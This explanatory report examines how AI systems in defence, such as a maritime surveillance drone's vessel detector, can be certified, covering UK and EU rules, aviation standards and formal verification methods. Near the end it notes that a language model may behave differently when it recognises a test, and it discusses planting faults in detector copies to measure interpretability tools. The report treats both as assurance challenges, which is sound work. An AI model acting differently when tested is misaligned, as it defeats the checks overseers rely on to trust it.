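Assessors then have to review the finished case, still mostly by hand. *LLMs as Judges* reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 documents. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) adds that auditors lack objective criteria for accepting a case, when ideally they would all reach the same verdict. The people running a certification scheme could check how far it is from that ideal by giving some cases to two assessors who don't confer. If the assessors often disagree, whether a supplier gets a certificate depends partly on who reviews its case.

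### The choices for whoever runs the scheme

Independent assessment is expensive and slow, and qualified assessors are scarce. Imperial College London's *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* identifies obstacles on the supply and demand sides of that market. It makes sense to assign the available assessors where the harm could be greatest. A team that forecasts demand for spare parts could assess its own system, with random checks by outsiders. An outsider should run at least the detection and stop tests for the drone.

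The scheme also has to settle what it certifies.

| Object of the certificate | What the assessor does | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Confirms that the supplier checks labels and logs changes | Whether this detector finds vessels |
| The model | Measures version 3 on a fixed set of recordings | How it works with another camera, or with the analysts |
| The system in one use | Tests the drone, detector and analysts in the strait | How it performs anywhere else |

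The French testing laboratory LNE certifies organisations' machine-learning processes. Certifying a system in one use supports the strongest claim but has to be repeated for every use. A scheme can reduce the work by auditing the supplier once, so that the assessors of each system don't have to re-examine the supplier's labelling procedures, but the audit shouldn't replace the tests.

A pass-or-fail verdict suits the decision on whether to fly, since the drone either flies or stays on the ground. A grade gives other buyers more information, but a single grade can hide a failure on one principle. The simplest solution is to print the measured figures next to the verdict. Another navy that needs 97 per cent detection could then see that version 3 doesn't meet its needs, even though that version passed.

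How long a certificate should last depends on how quickly its evidence becomes outdated. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from a Washington research centre, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, as the data, the adversary or the setting changes. A detector with fixed weights doesn't improve or decay by itself, but the traffic around it and the smugglers' tools change. The four-month doubling time for AI models' capabilities given in the UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) is therefore a poor guide here. A one-year certificate would cover each season once. The command could make it conditional on a monthly check against the patrol boat's record, and suspend it if the detection rate dropped.

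Some changes should reopen the certificate before it expires, but few of them affect all the evidence:

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that can probably stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Tests of detection, scores, explanations and the runtime monitor | Bench tests of the stop command |
| New camera | The same tests, plus an audit of the stored images | Bench tests of the stop command |
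| New theatre | The operating conditions, detection tests, monitor tests and trials with analysts | The audit of the supplier's procedures |
| New layout of the analyst's screen | Trials with analysts | Detection tests |
| New processor or operating system | Stop timings, replayed flags and a short detection test | Records of the training data |

In its directive JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence also requires teams that update an AI system to test its old behaviour as well as the new. It requires performance to be demonstrated again after a substantive change to the host system, such as a new processor. Hawkins and colleagues would repeat the whole deployment stage at every update. Small changes add up, so the scheme should also reopen everything after a fixed number of them, perhaps five.

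### How Britain decides

JSP 936 leaves the decision to the people who run defence. Each use of AI receives an ethical risk rating, which determines who can approve it. An organisation such as the Royal Navy can approve uses rated minor or moderate. Uses rated major go to a defence-wide committee, and those rated severe or critical go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers.

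The rating reflects the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. This spares senior officials from reviewing trivial cases, but a team that assumes its analysts will catch nearly every wrong flag also gets a lower rating, and therefore less scrutiny from senior officials, possibly before anyone has tested the analysts. The ministry could fix this by having teams use measured rates of how often safeguards work, or assume that a safeguard fails until someone has tested it.

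Each organisation's board must also submit an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence an auditor could check. Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee this work. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a UK Ministry of Defence report on the officers' first year, names 17 organisations that have appointed one and makes clear that the officers don't test or certify AI systems. The British arrangement is therefore closer to accreditation than to certification.

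In that report, the ministry describes its implementation as being at "a formative stage". Every officer raised the shortage of qualified people in their statement, and the ministry calls it the most significant challenge. Suppliers vary in ability, and the organisations want more consistent contract terms. In its more positive conclusion, the ministry credits the officers with "transforming policy into practice". But it doesn't say how many systems were assessed, refused or withdrawn, so an outsider can't tell whether the process has ever stopped a system from being used.

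CSIS finds that contracts don't yet include the directive's duties to monitor AI and renew its assurance. A command could therefore have to retest a detector that its supplier doesn't have to hand over. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 analysis by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who found eight areas where the directive is difficult to apply, including managing evidence.

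The second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for rating ethical risk, isn't publicly available, according to the AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion tool for British defence projects. Suppliers do have the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which the Defence AI Centre published in 2026. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes the handbook's templates for "model cards", short records of a model's purpose, performance and limits, and for "system cards", which cover the surrounding system. A completed card is a good index to an assurance case, but its claims still need supporting evidence.

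### European rules and the military exclusion

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by specialists from industry, universities and defence ministries, is offered as "food for thought" and is not binding. It recommends a gradual shift towards more assurance at runtime, meaning evidence gathered while a system operates rather than during its development. This suits learned components because no test set contains everything the drone will meet. It also means that some faults are found only once the system is in use, which is tolerable for an unarmed drone over open water but much less so for a weapon.

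An annex to the white paper defines properties of trustworthy AI and suggests ways to measure them. One entry advises measuring delays and errors and simulating attacks. The entries are useful headings for a test plan, but the command would still have to set the pass marks.

NATO's security accreditation and the EU's conformity assessment differ in how widely an approval applies. An accreditation covers one system in one environment, so another headquarters has to make its own decision. In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that its product meets legal requirements and may then sell it throughout the EU. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems assess their own products. A certificate from an outside body lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

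The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a navy can buy the surveillance drone without any EU conformity assessment. If it later lent the drone to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the exclusion would no longer cover that use, and the navy might find that nobody had kept the documents the Act requires. The European Defence Agency's white paper treats compliance with both civil and defence rules as a separate problem. If a system might ever serve both civil and military purposes, keeping the civil paperwork from the start is cheaper than reconstructing it later.

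### What civil aviation has managed so far

Aviation regulators have certified software for decades, so their progress with AI is a fair measure of how hard it is to certify. The EU's regulator, EASA, started with concept papers with guidance on machine learning that assists people. It proposed its first AI rules in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The newest concept paper, from June 2026, extends to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human user may be absent.

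The industry's own standard is also unfinished. A joint committee of the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has existed since 2019. In August 2025, the two bodies' slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publishing their guidelines on machine learning in aircraft. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the guidelines as a draft, due on 31 December, with supporting reports to follow in mid-2027. An American report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

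NATO's original plan to finish its own standard within a year looks very optimistic compared with the seven years of work in aviation. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called the aviation draft a "Process Standard". Aviation can rely on rules about process partly because a regulator also has to approve the aircraft. A vessel detector has no such regulator unless the navy appoints one.

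### Whether one Ally could accept another's certificate

Allies already rely on one another for some checks. Under STANAG 4107, a NATO agreement, one government can inspect a supplier's quality management on behalf of another. An inspector's finding that a factory calibrates its instruments properly applies equally to every customer, but a detection rate measured in one strait may not hold in another.

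JSP 936 gives some idea of how an Ally would treat a foreign certificate. Before British forces use AI from another country, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. The officer could use the certificate as evidence but would still have to make the decision.

A second navy that wanted to use version 3 would need to see:

- a digital fingerprint of the weights, to confirm that it has the same version
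- the operating conditions, and the results for each condition
- how the tester chose the recordings, and who paid the tester
- every failure, and every change since the test

With these it could accept part of the case and repeat the rest. It might accept the stop tests and the audit of the supplier, then test the detector on 500 passages from its own waters. The detector would have to mark at least 484 of them to support 95 per cent detection. This would take a quarter of the original effort, but the smaller test is harder to pass. A detector with a true rate of 97 per cent would pass only about two times in three.

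Secrecy makes all this harder. JSP 936 requires a model trained on classified data to be classified at least as highly as the data, so the second navy might not be allowed to load the detector onto its ordinary network. The list of failures, which an Ally needs most, would also be the most useful information for a smuggler.

Commercial secrecy causes a similar problem. CETaS (2024), a British research centre for technology and security, lists opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing among the risks of using industry's AI for national security. A supplier that built its detector on another company's model may be unable to say what data that model was trained on. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* discusses dividing a case into modules and hiding the contents of some of them. The reader can then see the claim but has to take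 the evidence on trust, and the paper calls this conflict between secrecy and safety fundamental.

The second country has two partial ways round this. An assessor from that country, with the right clearance, could read the hidden module at the supplier's premises and report only whether it supports the claim. Or the second navy could run its own recordings through the detector at a neutral test centre, without seeing the weights. This would give good evidence of how well the detector finds boats, but little help in explaining why it missed one. For low-risk uses that would probably be enough, but for anything connected to a weapon the second country should insist on reading the hidden module.

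### How certification goes wrong

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had compiled a safety case for the aircraft after the type had been in service for over thirty years. An official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the case largely as paperwork. It also criticised the independent adviser for not reading the reports it was supposed to check.

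The same could easily happen to a learned component. An assessor who suspects that a developer wrote the requirements after the tests can check the file history. If most of the 34 pieces of AMLAS evidence date from the fortnight before the review, the assessor should ask for working notes and earlier versions. Late dates aren't proof, since teams tidy up their documents, but a team that did the work at the time will have something older to show.

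Assessors can depend on the developer even when they work for a different company. If the supplier chooses and pays the laboratory, a strict laboratory will lose business to a lenient one. The command should pay instead, and keep a register of every application, including withdrawn ones. Otherwise a supplier could try several laboratories and show the buyer only the passing result. The assessor also needs its own access to recordings and logs, because it is not truly independent if the developer selects what it sees.

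The most common failure is that, after an honest assessment, people claim or assume more than the certificate covers. A brochure describes the detector as "certified for maritime surveillance", though the certificate covers only the supplier's procedures. Or a planner sends the drone to the Arctic because it passed its tests in the strait. Printing the limits on the first page of the certificate would help, but people in a hurry don't read certificates. Building some of the limits into the drone is safer. Before take-off, ordinary software could compare the fingerprint of the detector's weights, the date and the location with those on the certificate, and keep the drone on the ground if any didn't match. A commander could override this in an emergency, and the log would record who did.

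## Whether certification can verify properties of a trained model

Checking a fingerprint before take-off ensures that the drone carries the certified version of the detector, but it adds nothing to what the certificate establishes about that version. NATO has said that its certification standard will be a process standard. A sceptic could argue that such a certificate doesn't verify the detector at all:

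1. A process standard certifies conduct, meaning what developers and owners did.
2. Good conduct supports a claim about the product only if there is reason to think that such conduct produces the claimed property.
3. Even for ordinary software, engineers dispute how strong that reason is.
4. For a learned component the reason is weaker still, because nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights.
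5. Therefore a certificate of conduct does not verify the model.

The first premise is true by definition, although "conduct" can include running tests on the finished product. The second is also hard to reject. Hospitals trust hand-washing rules because they have counted infections with and without the rules. To have the same grounds for trusting a rule about checking image labels, NATO would need detection rates from many detectors, some built under the rule and some not. It has published no such figures, so for now an assessor has only the plausible idea that careful labelling helps.

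### Aircraft software as a precedent

Aircraft makers have long used evidence of how they developed a product to support claims about the product itself. To win approval for their software, they generally follow the guidance document DO-178C, which grades software by the harm its failure could cause. Level A is for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Software at higher levels must meet more objectives, most of which concern activities and documents. For example, one objective requires reviews to ensure that the software requirements satisfy those of the whole system.

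DO-178C gives little explanation of why software that meets these objectives should be safe enough. A study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, reconstructs the missing argument as an assurance case for each level from D to A. According to the study, the argument relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements, and the reasoning linking evidence to claims is hard to discern. Relying on the requirements can be fatal when they are flawed. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, much as its specification required.

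Critics add that an aircraft's safety case needs a failure rate, which a list of completed activities doesn't provide. In *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems*, Reinhardt (2013) found that Australian military aviation projects similarly struggled to evaluate the risk from systematic faults and from gaps in the evidence. He proposed a framework that focuses on how the product behaves within the whole system's design.

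Defenders can point to decades of flights in which software developed this way has very rarely failed to meet its requirements. That is good evidence that something in the process works, though it doesn't show which activities make it work. The third premise is therefore only partly right, because the dispute is more about why the process works than whether it does. But this defence depends on a long record, which learned components don't yet have.

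DO-178C also includes checks on the product, but they are far less useful for a trained network. Developers must measure how much of the code their tests exercise, because code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for. The detector's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions that run on every image, so a single picture of empty sea would exercise nearly all of it without testing whether the detector can find grey hulls in haze. This supports the fourth premise, since engineers can rely on neither the traces nor the coverage measurements to expose unwanted behaviour.

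### What a certificate can include besides conduct

A process standard can require each version of the product to pass an independent test, so that a certificate implies a measured fact about the detector, such as a minimum detection rate. A tester can count missed vessels without tracing anything to the model's weights. A sceptic can rightly answer that the test verifies the detection rate and the conduct doesn't, but this shows only that certificates of conduct alone can't verify a model's properties.

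The scheme can also certify the whole system, including its limits and monitors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents safety nets as a way to certify neural networks by designing for safety, and draws on research into aircraft collision avoidance. The surveillance drone's altitude limit and geographic boundary serve a similar purpose, and an assessor can verify them because they are ordinary code.

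A boundary works better against harmful actions than against omissions. It can stop the drone from flying somewhere dangerous, but it can't find a boat that the detector missed. Only another source, such as radar, could do that, and then the system's detection rate would depend on the radar too.

Sample tests and limits on behaviour do not establish claims about every possible input, such as "no change in brightness below this amount will make the detector lose this boat". Those claims need a mathematical proof, which engineers call **formal verification**.

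### A small proof by hand

Suppose a toy detector receives two numbers between 0 and 1 for each shape in the picture: its contrast with the water, x₁, and the sharpness of its edges, x₂. It has one hidden layer with two units. Each unit replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The detector flags the shape if the score is above zero. For a boat with contrast 0.6 and sharpness 0.4, h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and the score is 0.3, so the detector flags it. Would it still flag the boat if each input changed by up to 0.05?

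Interval bounds can verify that a trained model has a property for every combination of inputs within a given range. The method takes the smallest and largest possible value of each input and calculates the resulting bounds through the network, one step at a time. Testing individual examples can't verify this because there are infinitely many combinations.

| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
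| x₁ | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| x₂ | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| h₁ | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| h₂ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Score | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The score is lowest when h₁ is smallest and h₂ is largest, which gives 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.5 = 0.10. Since this is above zero, the detector flags the boat for every combination of h₁ and h₂ in the range.

If the inputs can change by 0.12, the same calculation gives a lower bound on the score of 0.76 − 0.44 − 0.5 = −0.18, which doesn't show whether the score can actually fall below zero. To reach −0.18, x₁ would have to be 0.48 in the first unit and 0.72 in the second at the same time, which is impossible. Because interval bounds ignore the fact that units share inputs, they fail to prove some true properties, although they never prove a false one.

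### Complete solvers and the difficulty of the problem

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) defines a complete verifier as one that must either produce an input that violates the requirement or prove that none exists. Such a verifier can do this for the toy detector by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the score simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.06 in the range. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.46 because both inputs are then at least 0.48. The detector flags the boat in both cases, which proves the claim. If the inputs can change by 0.2, the verifier finds a counterexample, because contrast 0.6 and sharpness 0.2 give a score of −0.1.

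Each hidden unit can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues presented a solver that avoids most of this splitting into cases. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of prototype networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The solver lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and corrects them as it goes. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver may have to split on some units but often doesn't.

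Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is hard in this sense even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

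These results concern the worst case, and the hard cases may depend on finely tuned weights that training would never produce. Soltanalian tested a version of this idea by adding small random noise to every weight, and proved under a standard assumption that some networks stay hard to verify. He doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, so a navy can't use the theory to predict how long verifying its own detector would take.

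In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, requires time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. This removed the support for one group of results about verifying neural networks. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, had used the hypothesis to argue that a simple verification method, listing every region where the network behaves linearly, is essentially the fastest possible.

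That conclusion could still be true. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. NP-completeness doesn't depend on the hypothesis, and P versus NP, the question of whether fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems, remains open.

The new algorithm won't speed up verification in practice either. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

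### Randomized smoothing

For networks too large for a solver, **randomized smoothing** gives a weaker guarantee that requires only the network's answers. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how far someone can alter the picture without changing the result of this vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, the safe distance is

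R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25 and the model labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies of a picture "vessel". With 95 per cent confidence, the probability p of that label is at least 0.988, so the certified radius R is about 0.56. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with colour values from 0 to 1, that radius allows a change of 0.1 to all three colour values of about ten pixels. If the change is spread evenly over the picture, each colour value can move by less than half of one brightness step out of 255.

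The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network, so the drone would have to classify thousands of copies of each image. Using more copies would increase R only slowly, from 0.86 if all 10,000 agreed to 1.00 if all 100,000 did.

### The 2026 verification competition

Solvers have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from July 2026, when the organisers ran 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding counterexamples in 1,182. It combines refined bounds with splitting, the same two ideas as in the toy example.

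The table shows the winner's results on six sets of problems.

| Task | Weights and other parameters | Changes to the input | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One step of 255 in each colour value | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Tiny movements, such as 0.01 millimetres | 99 of 100 |
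| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1 to 15 steps in each colour value | 36 of 45 |
| Small photographs, conventional network | 3.6 million | Small changes to each colour value | 177 of 200 |
| Everyday photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu row shows the progress most clearly. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186, taking at most about two minutes per check.

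The overall 94 per cent is a poor guide to how well tools could verify a new detector. Nearly a third of the problems came from one set of very small text classifiers, and the winner solved all of them. Without that set, its share falls to 91 per cent. A problem also counts as solved when a tool finds that the requirement is false. For traffic signs, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, and no tool proved that the requirement held in any case.

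The network most similar to the vessel detector was a simplified version of YOLO, a common object detector, that took images of 52 by 52 pixels. At least one box had to still mark the same object after small changes to the image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases, which is encouraging, but the designers had replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one to make verification feasible.

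Networks that are easier to verify can be worse at their task. Even when trained to make proofs possible, one network classified only 57 per cent of unaltered small photographs correctly. A solver could prove, for only 35 per cent of the photographs, that the answer was correct and would stay the same under changes of eight brightness steps. A command that required proofs might therefore have to accept more missed vessels.

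Solvers can be wrong. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, while the winner reported 123. The designers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose false proofs. Solvers also usually assume exact arithmetic, but a drone's processor rounds its results, which can change an answer close to the limit. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check, and an assessor should ask for the same.

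The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a difficult case for anyone who certifies tools by how they were developed. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months, mostly with an AI coding tool, and call it "vibe-coded". A process auditor would probably have rejected it. Yet it solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error, while the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, a tool based on several years of published research. This case shows why the organisers test the tools, though one case doesn't show that careful processes are useless.

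### From small changes to fog and smugglers

ISO/IEC (2023) describes ISO/IEC 24029-2, the international standard on these methods, as a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove that neural networks are robust. A contract that cites the standard should still name the property, the range of inputs and the network version, because "robust" can mean very different things. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 24029-2*, the proposal for the standard, defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any conditions", whereas the competition's proofs for image networks mostly cover small changes to particular pictures.

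NATO's reliability principle calls for robustness within the stated use case, which for the surveillance system includes light haze. Haze dims the light from a hull and adds light of its own. When visibility is five kilometres, only about 30 per cent of the original contrast remains at two kilometres. If a dark hull has a brightness of 50 out of 255 and the haze has a brightness of 200, the hull appears in the image at about 155. This change of 105 steps is far larger than the one step that the proofs for the vision transformers allow.

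The camera's own movement creates a similar gap. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers 0.01 millimetres in less than half a millionth of a second.

A team could get closer by treating the density of the haze as a single unknown. If a formula turns a clear picture into a hazy one, a solver can try to prove that the detector flags the boat at every density up to a limit. One set of 72 competition problems works somewhat like this, using a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the winner solved them all. But such a proof covers only the haze in the formula, while real haze can be patchy and may come with glare or rain.

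Each of these picture proofs also starts from one picture, so it can't cover a boat that nobody has filmed. A tester could combine proof with sampling. If a solver proved that the detector's answer was correct and stable for 1,917 of 2,000 randomly drawn passages, the tester could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the same was true of at least 95 per cent of passages in the strait. This claim is stronger than an ordinary detection rate, but it is still statistical and applies only to traffic like the sample.

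An adversary can make changes outside the range that a proof covers. Smugglers who repaint a hull, for example, change a few hundred pixels completely, but the proof applies only to slight changes in each pixel. Such a proof would help more against someone tampering with the video feed, provided the changes stayed that small.

Formal verification suits components whose inputs have a clear physical meaning. The ACAS Xu networks receive five measurements of the aircraft's situation, so engineers can specify when a given warning would be wrong. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a collision-avoidance controller that performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input range. Only verification revealed its vulnerability to unlikely gusts of wind.

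For the surveillance system, engineers could probably prove that the ordinary code behind the stop command always cancels a detour, given stated assumptions about the hardware, which would directly support the governability principle. They can't prove that the system marks every vessel, because nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels are vessels.

### General-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model widens the gap. The agent that plans patrols and writes reports can receive almost any text, and its requirements, such as "Reports shall be accurate", concern meaning and don't translate into limits on a few numbers. Size is another obstacle, since DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition.

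The competition's text problems show that a proof can currently cover only a small part of such a system. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A separate network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the lists, for example to recognise when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, researchers drew a box around the numbers for its paraphrases, and the solver had to prove that the small network gave the right answer everywhere in the box.

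The winner proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody anticipated may fall outside the box. The proofs cover only the small network, not the language model that produced the numbers.

Sampling is also less reliable for these models, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An assessor can verify more about the ordinary software around the agent. For example, it may be possible to prove that no report leaves the headquarters without an analyst's approval, but not that the report is true.

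### Interpretability as evidence

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network's computations do. If it succeeded completely, an assessor could trace "vessels longer than 10 metres" to the parts of the detector that handle it, which would undermine the sceptic's fourth premise. Researchers have come close for very small networks. In 2024, Gross and colleagues worked out how small networks built like language models pick the largest of several numbers, and used this to write shorter proofs of the networks' accuracy.

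Nothing comparable exists for the large models that armed forces want to use. Tools that analyze a model's internal activity can suggest what it represents, but an assessor needs to predict its behavior. In an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, three such tools did not improve predictions of how a language model would respond to edited inputs.

The command could try to measure how well a tool finds faults by training several copies of the detector to rely on wakes, or on some other misleading clue, and counting how many of these planted faults the tool reveals. But a good score could make the tool look more reliable than it is, because the tools in that experiment had already proved useful on models with planted behaviours.

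For now, interpretability is more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. If a researcher finds that part of the detector responds strongly to wakes, the tester can film boats drifting with their engines off and count how many the detector misses. The approving officer can rely on that count even if the researcher has misunderstood the network. If the researcher finds nothing suspicious, the officer learns very little, because nobody knows how many faults such a search misses.
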